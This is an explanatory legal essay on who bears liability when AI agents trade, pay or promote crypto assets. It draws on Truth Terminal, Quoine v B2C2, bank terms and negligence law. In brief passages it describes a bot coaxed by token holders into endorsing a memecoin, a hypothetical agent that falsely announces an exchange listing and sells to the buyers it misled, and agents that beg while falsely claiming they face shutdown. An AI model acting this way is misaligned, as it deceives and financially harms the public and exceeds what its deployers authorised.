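# Who is liable when an AI agent funded by one party and run by another causes financial harm

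## Agents that handle money and the people behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps toward a goal. Some agents now hold cryptocurrency, trade it, make payments and promote assets to the public, often without a person approving each step. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or owe damages, and anyone who loses money through its actions has to seek compensation from a person or company behind it. Often one party trains the model, another runs the agent and a third supplies the money, so there may be several parties to claim against. How the law should divide the loss among them is unsettled.

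### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on the social network X, showed in 2024 how widely these roles can be split among different people. Its maker is Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer living in rural New Zealand. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey started from Llama, a language model that anyone can download, and trained it further through conversations with a modified version of another model, Claude Opus.

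The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the bot that summer and began to chat with it in public. The bot soon asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for changes to the model and another $20,000 to $30,000 for "a little bit of financial security", according to Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that on July 9, 2024, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted.

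In October a stranger minted a memecoin, a crypto token based on a joke and the attention it attracts. It was called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, after a crude internet meme that kept turning up in the bot's posts. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, attribute the token to an anonymous developer, and Protos reports that Ayrey admitted neither he nor the bot created it. The popular story that the AI launched its own currency is therefore wrong, but the bot did promote the token. According to Squiffs, traders who already held GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, until it posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (Solana is the network on which the token trades). The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the promotion. The two accounts are compatible, because other people's posts reached the bot as input whether or not Ayrey added anything.

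GOAT had a market value of $4,000 at launch and $19 million when Squiffs wrote about it. About a week after the endorsement, Blockworks, a crypto news site, reported a value of just under $300 million, and The Information reports a rise to more than $500 million in ten days. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so holders could never have collectively cashed out that amount.

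For the same reason, a later fall in market value does not measure what buyers lost, since it includes tokens that early holders got for almost nothing. The people at risk were those who bought late, and late buyers of memecoins generally did badly. Roberts (2026), looking back on 2025, lists falls of 91% for Dogwifhat, 93% for $TRUMP and 99% for $LIBRA. Someone who bought GOAT near its height and held it through a fall of that size would have lost more than 90% of their money.

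Most of the other evidence contradicts Squiffs's description of the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence". Protos reports that Ayrey personally controls the bot, modifies its code and could shut it down at any moment. In the interview with Agnew, Ayrey describes selecting among branches, the alternative continuations that the model generates, and steering toward the more novel ones. Blockworks also reports that the AI writes the posts and Ayrey approves them. In his public statement, as relayed by ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey emphasizes the bot's role, saying that it wrote all its posts itself and that he put no information into its prompts.

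Even if that statement is true, Ayrey could still have controlled what the public read, because someone who writes none of the drafts but chooses which ones go out can veto any of them. None of these accounts describes how the GOAT endorsement went out, so it is uncertain whether Ayrey reviewed and approved that post. He was aware of the general drift, however. Squiffs quotes him as saying that all of the bot's branches had become "coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions from other accounts.

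The bot never legally owned the wallet. In the statement that ChainCatcher relays, Ayrey said he managed it, would move it to a trust or similar entity, and would leave its tokens alone until a transparent governance process existed. By January 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, a foundation had taken over management of the bot's wallet and intellectual property. That month Ayrey and a finance committee agreed to sell part of the bot's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, to an anonymous buyer in a private deal, and they used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, valued the whole portfolio at $43 million on paper, across more than 500 donated tokens, most of which could not have been sold in bulk without crashing their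 price.

The latest dated evidence therefore indicates that the foundation and the people who run it control the wallet. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that Ayrey has announced a final migration of the treasury, but moving tokens to a new address does not by itself change who controls them.

Andreessen's position is simpler. Protos argues that he knew he was giving money to Ayrey and not to a piece of software. He got no stake in return. His firm later supported Ayrey under its own program for open-source AI, and *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) described that money as "grant funding (not an investment)". Funders need not be rich. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a flood of agents that beg strangers for $20 and claim that they face shutdown without it, some of them posing as children.

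### Who can see and change what

In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives to work out who might be held responsible for an agent's actions. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), sorts the parties by what each can and cannot control. The table below follows that approach with slightly different roles. It adds a row for the funder because none of the nine kinds of actor on IMDA's working list is a person who only supplies money.

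| Party | Who it is | What it can see and change | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trains the underlying AI model | Training data, safety training, test results, terms of use; access, if the model runs on its own servers | How others configure and instruct the agent |
| System provider | The company that builds an agent product from a model and tools | The choice of tools, built-in instructions, approval steps, activity records | What customers use the product for and what data they connect |
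| Deployer | The person or firm that sets an agent running for its own purposes and can configure or stop it | Goals, permissions, spending limits, monitoring, the decision to stop | The model's basic tendencies; flaws in a product it bought |
| User | Someone who gives tasks to an agent that another party provides | Their own instructions; approvals, where the agent asks for them | The design of the system |
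| Funder | Someone who gives, lends or invests the money an agent works with but does not run it; also called a sponsor | The amount of money, its timing and any conditions on it | The agent's daily actions, unless the conditions provide for reports or a veto |
| Third party | Anyone else whom the agent's actions affect | Very little before the harm; afterwards, a complaint or a lawsuit | Nearly everything above |

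The parties in this chain know and control different things. The model developer has the most influence over how a model tends to behave but knows the least about where it will be used. A deployer knows its agent is trading tokens with real money and can cap the amount, but cannot retrain the model. Components the deployer adds, such as long-term memory or a wallet connection, may also interact with the model in ways the developer never tested.

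One person can hold several roles. In the case of Truth Terminal, Ayrey was both system provider and deployer. Meta, which trained Llama, was the model developer. Because people download and run Llama themselves, Meta could not have cut off the bot's access the way a company can when customers reach its model over the internet. Andreessen was the funder, and the people who bought GOAT were third parties.

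It can be hard to tell a user from a deployer. IMDA's group discussed an imaginary consumer, Alice, who uses a ready-made personal assistant. It considered treating her as a deployer because her instructions set the assistant's goals and limits, but settled on user. A person who gives an agent a wallet and leaves it to trade on their account is more clearly a deployer, whatever the size of the operation.

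### The forms of liability

The parties in the chain can divide risks by contract. A model developer's terms, for instance, may make the deployer responsible for whatever the agent does. But a contract ordinarily binds only those who made it, so someone outside it who loses money has to rely on legal rules that apply without an agreement. There are several such rules, and they differ mainly in what the person who lost money has to prove.

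To succeed in negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below a reasonable standard, that this failure caused the loss, and that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of loss. A deployer who gives an agent a large budget and never checks its activity risks a negligence claim. A deployer who took every sensible precaution has a defense, even if the agent did great damage.

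Under strict liability, a party can be liable for a loss without having been careless. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighboring mine. The resulting rule makes a landowner liable for the escape of certain dangerous things without proof of negligence. The claimant must still show that the thing or activity caused the loss, and the law usually limits strict liability to particular dangers.

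Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong committed by another. The standard example is an employer, which has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while on a delivery, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. In its usual modern form, the claimant has to prove the defect and the harm, but not who in the factory made the mistake. Under both rules, the company can be liable without being at fault itself (strict liability), but only if the employee committed a wrong or the product had a defect.

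Several parties may be liable for the same loss, and a claim by one of them that another pay its share is called contribution. Suppose a court finds a deployer and a system provider both liable for a loss of $100,000 and sets their shares at 70% and 30%. In many legal systems, the claimant can collect the full amount from either of them. If the system provider pays it all, it can claim $70,000 from the deployer. But if the deployer has only $20,000, the system provider recovers that and bears the remaining $80,000, far more than its $30,000 share. IMDA's group discussed a similar scheme, in which the law names one party to pay the victim first and leaves it to recover from the others. The victim would avoid a long technical dispute over whether the model, the product or the instructions were to blame, though the defendants would still face it. The group noted that choosing which party pays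 first would be complex.

All these rules have two main aims: compensation, which means restoring the victim, as far as money can, to their position before the harm, and deterrence, which means giving people a reason to prevent the harm. IMDA lists two more considerations, holding those at fault to account and leaving room for innovation, and both affect how far a rule should go.

Liability deters a deployer through the costs it expects to pay. A safeguard that costs $20,000 and removes a 5% chance of a $1,000,000 loss prevents $50,000 in losses on average, so society gains from it. A deployer that expects to pay for the whole loss will buy the safeguard, but one that expects to pay for only a tenth will not, because the safeguard would save it just $5,000 on average.

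Compensation is easier to get from a defendant with money, and deterrence is more effective against one who can change what the agent does. A large company that runs its own agent fits both descriptions, but an individual with few assets who runs an agent on somebody else's money fits only the second.

### The token case

The token case is invented. It broadly resembles Truth Terminal but has fewer uncertainties, so that different rules can be applied to the same facts.

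In a hypothetical case, a funder gives an agent $300,000, sets no limits on its use, and keeps no right to reports. A deployer with $100,000 of its own runs the agent on a commercial AI model and tells it to grow its wallet, without saying how. Unprompted, the agent buys a little-known token, then falsely announces to the public that a cryptocurrency exchange is about to list it, which would let the exchange's customers trade it. Such news tends to raise a token's price. Buyers push the price up, and the agent sells at the peak. The price then collapses, and the buyers lose a total of $2,000,000. The agent's wallet still holds $300,000.

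The token case is harsher than Truth Terminal's in three ways. First, the agent's announcement is a false statement of fact that people relied on, whereas Truth Terminal expressed enthusiasm for GOAT as what it openly called a funny meme. Second, the agent profits by selling to the people it misled. The GOAT in Truth Terminal's wallet during the rise came as gifts, according to Blockworks, and Ayrey said at the time that he had made no trades since the excitement began. Third, no person sees the agent's announcement before it goes out, whereas Ayrey reportedly approved posts.

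The buyers suffered pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to them or damage to their property. Negligence law compensates this kind of loss less readily. Even if the buyers could take everything in the wallet and everything the deployer owns, they would recover only $400,000, or 20% of their loss. They would bear the remaining $1,600,000 unless the model developer or the funder is also liable. The funder's liability is the most disputed because the funder only provided money.

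Some facts remain open because the rules weigh them differently. The model developer's tests may or may not have shown that the model tends to make false claims when pursuing a financial goal. The deployer may have built the agent itself or bought it from a system provider. The deployer may have been able to require approval for public posts but did not, or it may have lacked that option.

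## When an agent's trades and payments bind the person behind it

When an AI agent buys a bad token, orders the wrong goods or pays the wrong person, the loss usually falls first on the person it acts for. Contract law determines whether the other side can hold that person to the deal, and payment law determines whether a bank has to refund a transfer its customer did not want. These rules settle many losses before anyone considers a tort claim, which is a lawsuit over a civil wrong other than a broken contract. If the deal stands and no refund is due, the person behind the agent has lost the money, however surprising the agent's behavior was.

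### Whose act it is

A contract normally requires two parties who intend to be bound. Software can place an order that no person had in mind, so the law needs a rule of attribution to determine whose act the order is.

The U.S. E-SIGN Act (2000) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to a message without an individual reviewing it at the time. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because such an agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law, mostly state law, determines when the action is attributable to that person.

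Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA, 1999). Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The official commentary treats the program as a tool whose user is responsible for its results. An electronic agent therefore differs from an agent in the older legal sense, a person who acts for someone else. An employer can sometimes escape a deal by showing that an employee neither had nor appeared to have authority to make it. That defense is hard to establish if the software is only a tool.

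Under UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, can undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual has to report the error promptly and return what they received. But the provision concerns the individual's own mistakes, and it is doubtful that it covers mistakes by their software.

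In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that takes effect only where a country enacts it. According to Digital Bytes' *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, the Model Law supports contracts made through automated systems, including AI, and has rules on attribution and unexpected outcomes that do not require the system to be a legal person. The parties to a contract can agree how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

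An agent's unexpected action binds the user unless the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent offers $50,000 for a $1,000 laptop, the seller should realize that something has gone wrong, but a seller offered $1,300 can probably keep the money.

An agent can follow its instructions and still act in a way the person behind it did not intend. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce transaction costs and routes a payment through an intermediary that creates regulatory trouble, which its user would never have approved. IMDA's working group thinks courts can look to the person who instructed an agent when it follows those instructions, but that it is difficult to find any human intention behind the act when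 it departs from them.

Roman law could cap this exposure. The head of a household could place a fund, the *peculium*, under the practical control of someone subject to his authority, such as a son or a slave. According to Digital Bytes, people who dealt with that person might recover only up to the value of the fund, but the head of the household could owe more if he had ordered the transaction or appointed the person to run a business or a ship. The modern attribution rules have no such cap. A deployer who gives an agent a $10,000 wallet and lets it order $50,000 of goods on credit owes the supplier $50,000.

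### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known dispute over a mistake in trades between two programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell. Quoine failed to update some security credentials, so its platform lost access to outside price data and used a fallback price. B2C2's algorithm then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

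Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets a party escape a contract if it made a mistake and the other side knew of it when they contracted. Programs had made these contracts with no person on either side watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when writing the program, because a deterministic program, one that always produces the same output from the same input, does what its programmer built it to do. B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake, so the contracts stood.

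The dissenting judge started from the outcome and doubted that "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" should bind anyone without a further check. He asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have seen the trades as anything but the result of a gross error. Under that test, the trades could be reversed.

Both tests become harder to apply when the program is an AI agent. A language model does not follow rules written for each situation, and it can act differently on the same input. There may also be no single programmer. The model developer shaped the model's tendencies, the system provider wrote the built-in instructions and the deployer set the goal, and perhaps none of them thought about the kind of trade in dispute. If a court looked only for a programmer who knew of the mistake, it would rarely find one, and nearly every trade would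 stand. IMDA's group also saw a risk that those who control an agent could disclaim responsibility because it behaved unexpectedly.

Suppose an agent finds a token on sale at a hundredth of its usual price, writes in its working notes that the price is probably an error, and buys all it can. On the majority's approach, the seller would probably lose because no person knew of the mistake. Under the dissent's test, a reasonable trader would have spotted it at once. IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning is itself generated text and may not show accurately how the model reached its decision, so a court could be wrong to treat the agent's notes as proof of knowledge.

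The dissent's test suits AI agents better in one respect, since it does not depend on finding a human mind behind each trade. UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions is also closer to this test, because it covers what the other party should have known. However, the test makes trades less certain. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but at 20% above the market a trader could not be sure that a sale was final until a court had ruled on what was commercially reasonable. *Quoine* concerned only deterministic programs and one doctrine of mistake, so courts remain free to treat AI agents differently.

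Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on a remedy in advance. IMDA describes a company whose agents buy goods all week while its staff review the purchases only weekly. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days. That works with regular suppliers, but an agent that trades with strangers on a crypto network will seldom have such a right.

### The mistaken $250,000 transfer

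On February 22, 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it had, which the bot valued at about $250,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, with $50,000 and an instruction to "make no mistakes", and that the error came within three days of launch.

The wallet had started with $50,000, so most of the amount that left it was gains or later receipts. Whoever owned the wallet bore the loss, except for anything the stranger chose to return. The bot was not connected to a brokerage account, and the transfer did not go through a bank. Once a crypto network has confirmed a transfer, normally no institution can reverse it.

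The owner might still have had a claim against the stranger. In many legal systems, a person who receives money by mistake has to return it, even without a contract. The claim would cover the excess over the intended tip. The owner would first have to find the person behind an X account and a wallet address. By then, that person might have spent the money in good faith, which can be a defense.

The owner would also have to show a mistake in the legal sense, which is difficult here, as in *Quoine*, because no human held a false belief about that transfer. The difference between a small tip and the entire wallet would help the owner, since few people would believe that a bot's owner meant to give a stranger everything in it.

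### Who bears the risk under the terms of service

A commercial platform's terms usually make the customer responsible for an agent's trades and payments. Finder compared the disclosures of platforms that opened AI trading to retail customers in 2026 and found that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The table shows four of the products.

| Product | What the customer bears | Controls available |
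|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | All risk of trades the agent executes; Robinhood does not supervise or audit connected agents | Separately funded account; a notification for each trade; disconnection at any time |
| Public Agents | Sole responsibility for judging a strategy's suitability and checking the instructions | Approval of each agent before it goes live |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade; any departure from the generated strategy | Trading rules set in advance, which the customer can test on past data |
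| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for their own trading activity | Isolated sub-account; limits on capital, assets and trade size |

The controls limit how much a customer can lose, but the customer still bears any loss. An agent confined to a sub-account holding $2,000 cannot spend the rest of its user's savings. Robinhood's support staff can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. That would help establish what went wrong, but it does not oblige Robinhood to pay.

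Investor protection schemes do not compensate users for an agent's mistaken trades. In the US, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. Finder points out that it does not cover losses when an agent at a solvent brokerage buys a stock its user never wanted.

Several large US banks restricted AI agents' access to customer accounts in late 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log into customer accounts or carry out transactions, though customers can give some services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorize.

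In November, Citi added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer gives an agent their login anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorized by the customer, and it has no duty to investigate even if the action contradicts the customer's instructions. The same applies if the login leaks and someone else uses it. The customer is also responsible for an agent's errors, unintended actions and actions beyond its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

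The new section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides. A customer could therefore be worse off when an outside agent makes an error than when Citi's own agent makes the same error on the same instruction. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* similarly lets the bank treat requests from outside tools as coming directly from the customer. But Wells Fargo customers who let another person into their accounts are also responsible for what that person does through the bank's own AI tools.

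Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* reach much the same result with a general clause that does not mention AI. A customer who shares a login is responsible for every transfer the third party makes, "even if that third-party exceeds your authorization", subject to separate provisions on unauthorized use. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Citizens emailed customers a warning about agents in November, that PNC changed its terms the same week, and that the banks say they will not reverse transactions that automated assistants start, even if they were mistakes.

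The banks have a reasonable argument, since they did not choose the agent and cannot test it. The underlying problem, described in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), is that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. If banks had to refund every payment that a customer later blamed on the agent, some customers would make false claims.

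But the banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. And a customer who uses an agent carefully may be no better able than the bank to prevent a leak at the company that runs the agent.

American Express, by contrast, is extending purchase protection to transactions that agents carry out, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. Its system records the cardholder's intent and sets spending limits, and the agent gets restricted payment credentials instead of the cardholder's full login. Because American Express can see what the customer asked for, it can tell an agent's error from a customer's change of mind much more easily than a bank that sees only a password.

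Terms like Citi's may not be fully enforceable. Members of IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving it with the end user, who has the least bargaining power. Some countries limit such disclaimers by statute, as Singapore does with its Unfair Contract Terms Act. US regulators are examining whether the banks' policies on agents are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

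### When a payment is unauthorized

Consumer payment law can override a bank's terms. The main US rules are in Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50. A consumer who reports later can bear up to $500, or more if 60 days pass after a statement that shows the transfer. Neither the bank's contract nor the consumer's carelessness can raise these amounts.

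An exception applies when a consumer gives someone else a card or login. That person's transfers count as authorized, even those that go beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability to the customer.

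The exception refers to a "person", and an AI agent is not one. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the login, or treat the agent as a tool through which the consumer made the payment. The consumer would probably bear the loss either way. If a shopping agent with its user's bank login paid $900 for a jacket after being told to spend no more than $90, the bank would probably owe no refund. The user would have a much stronger claim if they had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments.

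If a hacker instead steals the login from the company that runs the agent and empties the account, the customer never gave the hacker the login. That transfer appears to meet the legal definition of unauthorized. If it does, Citi's clause on leaked logins conflicts with the rule that a contract cannot increase a consumer's liability. The bank could reply that the customer was the one who first shared the login. Lawyers expect such disputes to reach the courts, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law.

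Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 and the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If credentials were stolen, the payer may have to bear the first £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, and all of it if they were grossly negligent in protecting the credentials. A record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the payer consented.

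The buyer of the $900 jacket therefore has a better argument in London or Paris than in New York. They can say that they consented only to purchases of up to $90. The bank would answer that the buyer consented in the agreed form by letting the agent use their credentials, and that giving a login to outside software was grossly negligent. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

European law also provides a safer route. Licensed companies called payment initiation service providers can start a payment from a customer's account with the customer's consent. If an unauthorized payment goes through one of them, the customer's bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. This is the pay-first arrangement that IMDA's group discussed, already used in a narrower field.

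These protections would do little for the deployer in the token case. Regulation E covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes, so it doesn't cover business accounts. For wire transfers from business accounts, US law generally lets a bank rely on a payment order if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. When the owner of a crypto wallet holds the keys, there is no bank to refund a payment. If the agent had sent its $300,000 to the wrong address, the deployer could have pursued only the recipient, or perhaps the supplier of a faulty product.

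### What contract cannot do for strangers

The buyers in the token case never agreed to these terms, so under the doctrine of privity they ordinarily cannot enforce them. For example, if the developer's terms prohibit using its model for market manipulation, the developer can act on a breach, but the buyers cannot sue for it.

Any buyers who bought their tokens from the agent's own wallet have a contract with the deployer. They may be able to undo it and reclaim the price because a false statement led them into it. But buyers on a crypto exchange often cannot tell who sold to them, and many would have bought from other holders who had said nothing false.

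Privity also protects the buyers, because a disclaimer in the developer's terms ordinarily does not bind people who are not parties to them. A clause requiring the deployer to reimburse the developer would not reduce the buyers' claim either, and it might be worth little to the developer. If the buyers won $1,600,000 from the developer, it could claim the full sum back only from the deployer, who has $100,000. Most of the buyers would usually start with a negligence claim.

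## Ordinary negligence law is enough

Many lawyers think courts can handle AI agents with the rules they already apply to careless drivers, doctors and builders. On this view, an agent is a tool, and the people who make or run it should pay for the harm it causes if they failed to take reasonable care. If they all took reasonable care, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

The most detailed official case for this view comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge that explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology. Its Legal Statement of July 2026 covers unintended harm from AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with such harm without a new liability regime. Where there is a contract, a claim would start there. In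 an example from Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI system underestimated Christmas demand would rely on its contract with the supplier. People with no contract mostly have to rely on negligence.

The statement binds no court, and few AI cases have reached judgment. The Taskforce also exists to promote the use of English law for technology, which gives it some reason to find that law adequate. However, Herbosch (2025), a law professor with no such mission, reached a similar conclusion in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that scholars overstate how far AI disrupts tort law because they assume that a new technology needs new rules. Herbosch would adjust negligence and product liability for AI agents rather than replace them.

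Supporters also argue that negligence rewards care. Some members of IMDA's group objected that strict liability would treat firms that invested in testing and guardrails the same as firms that did not. But strict liability also rewards firms that prevent accidents, because they have fewer to pay for. Herbosch points out that negligence gives victims a reason to be careful too, because they bear the losses that remain after the defendant has taken care. This advantage matters only if victims can do something to avoid the harm.

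### Duty and breach

A claimant first has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. This is easy where the relationship is familiar. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* cites the Taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes a duty to the patient whether or not software helps to read the scan. Herbosch also says that a deployer's duty comes from its relationship with the victim, and that using AI neither creates nor removes it.

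The duty of care is less certain further up the supply chain. The provider of a scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. A provider that has already sent out updates to fix risks may be more likely to owe one, which seems to penalize diligence. But A&O Shearman point out that withholding updates makes harm more likely and could put the provider in breach if a court finds a duty anyway.

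The Taskforce thinks a model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model, because such a model has so many possible uses. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for stabbings. An exception applies to someone who creates a "source of danger", for instance by building a model without suitable safeguards while knowing the harm its misuse could cause, but the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, since misusing an AI model can do far more damage than misusing a knife. The comparison also fits the token case poorly, because nobody there misused the model.

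The next element, breach, depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. The Taskforce expects that a professional who skips due diligence on an AI system, or fails to oversee its output, will often be negligent. Herbosch asks whether the deployer could reasonably rely on the particular agent, given how well it suited the task and how closely the deployer supervised it. Even choosing an agent that outperforms people could be negligent, for example if a doctor uses one that is better than human doctors but clearly worse than other agents that are readily available.

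US judges sometimes put the question as a sum, following Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a person could review an agent's public posts for $10,000 a year, and the review would remove a 2% yearly chance of a $2,000,000 loss. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, so a deployer that skips the review is careless. If the review cost $100,000 a year, skipping it would be reasonable, and the victims of a false post would recover nothing in negligence.

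In practice nobody knows these numbers precisely. IMDA's group found it hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable for an agent meant to make decisions without detailed instructions. Human review also becomes harder to sustain as agents work faster. The group discussed a graduated approach, in which the deployer monitors routine actions and a person must authorize significant ones.

### Causation and foreseeable harm

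The claimant must then prove that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. With an AI agent, that can mean showing what it would have done under different instructions or with an added safeguard. The Taskforce suggests that a court could draw inferences against a defendant who failed to keep records, and that experts could run simulations. An expert might run the agent from the token case a hundred times with an instruction to check every public claim and a hundred times without it. This works only if someone has kept the same version of the model and a record of the agent's inputs.

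Several parties may also have been careless at once. Under the principle of material contribution, a court can hold a party liable if its carelessness contributed materially to the damage, even if the claimant cannot show that the damage would not have happened without it. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) relays the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why the courts could not use this approach for AI harms.

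Material contribution would help a claimant who can show that both the model developer and the deployer were careless but cannot separate their effects. It does not help if neither was careless. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce also accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

The Taskforce thinks an agent's own decision usually does not break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the loss, although a criminal's free choice often does. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer's exposure to liability grows with what its system can do without people.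 But the Taskforce is discussing causation here, so liability presumably still requires a duty and a breach. Its general position remains that, without fault, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

Finally, the loss must not be too remote. The kind of loss must have been foreseeable, but the defendant need not have foreseen how it would happen. IMDA's paper gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The deployer may not have expected theft, but could have expected the agent to cause financial losses somehow, for example through bad trades. Herbosch relies on the same distinction to argue that negligence law still applies when agents are unpredictable.

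The argument is strongest for a system with one job. Herbosch assumes that current AI handles specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers, and accepts that more autonomous systems might cause categories of harm that nobody could predict. A general-purpose agent that can browse, write code and spend money is already closer to those more autonomous systems. But every publicized incident makes the next one easier to foresee. Some of IMDA's members argued that, since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, anyone who uses one has foreseen and accepted that risk. Taken literally, this would make every loss foreseeable, so the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability.

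In English law, a claimant's own carelessness, known as contributory negligence, may reduce the damages but does not defeat the claim. The Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards that another route would avoid.

### The rule against recovering pure economic loss

The case for negligence works reasonably well for a crashed car or a missed tumor. But an agent that trades and promotes tokens causes pure economic loss, and in England and most of the United States, a person who carelessly causes such loss is generally not liable for it.

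In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors digging up a road carelessly cut the cable that powered a steel factory. The metal in the furnace lost £368 in value, and the factory lost £400 in profit on it. The factory also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could not process while the power was off. The English Court of Appeal awarded the first two sums, because they followed from damage to the factory's property, but refused the £1,767.

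The leading American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court rejected the charterer's claim because the propeller belonged to the ship's owner, and the charterer had lost money only because of its contract with that owner.

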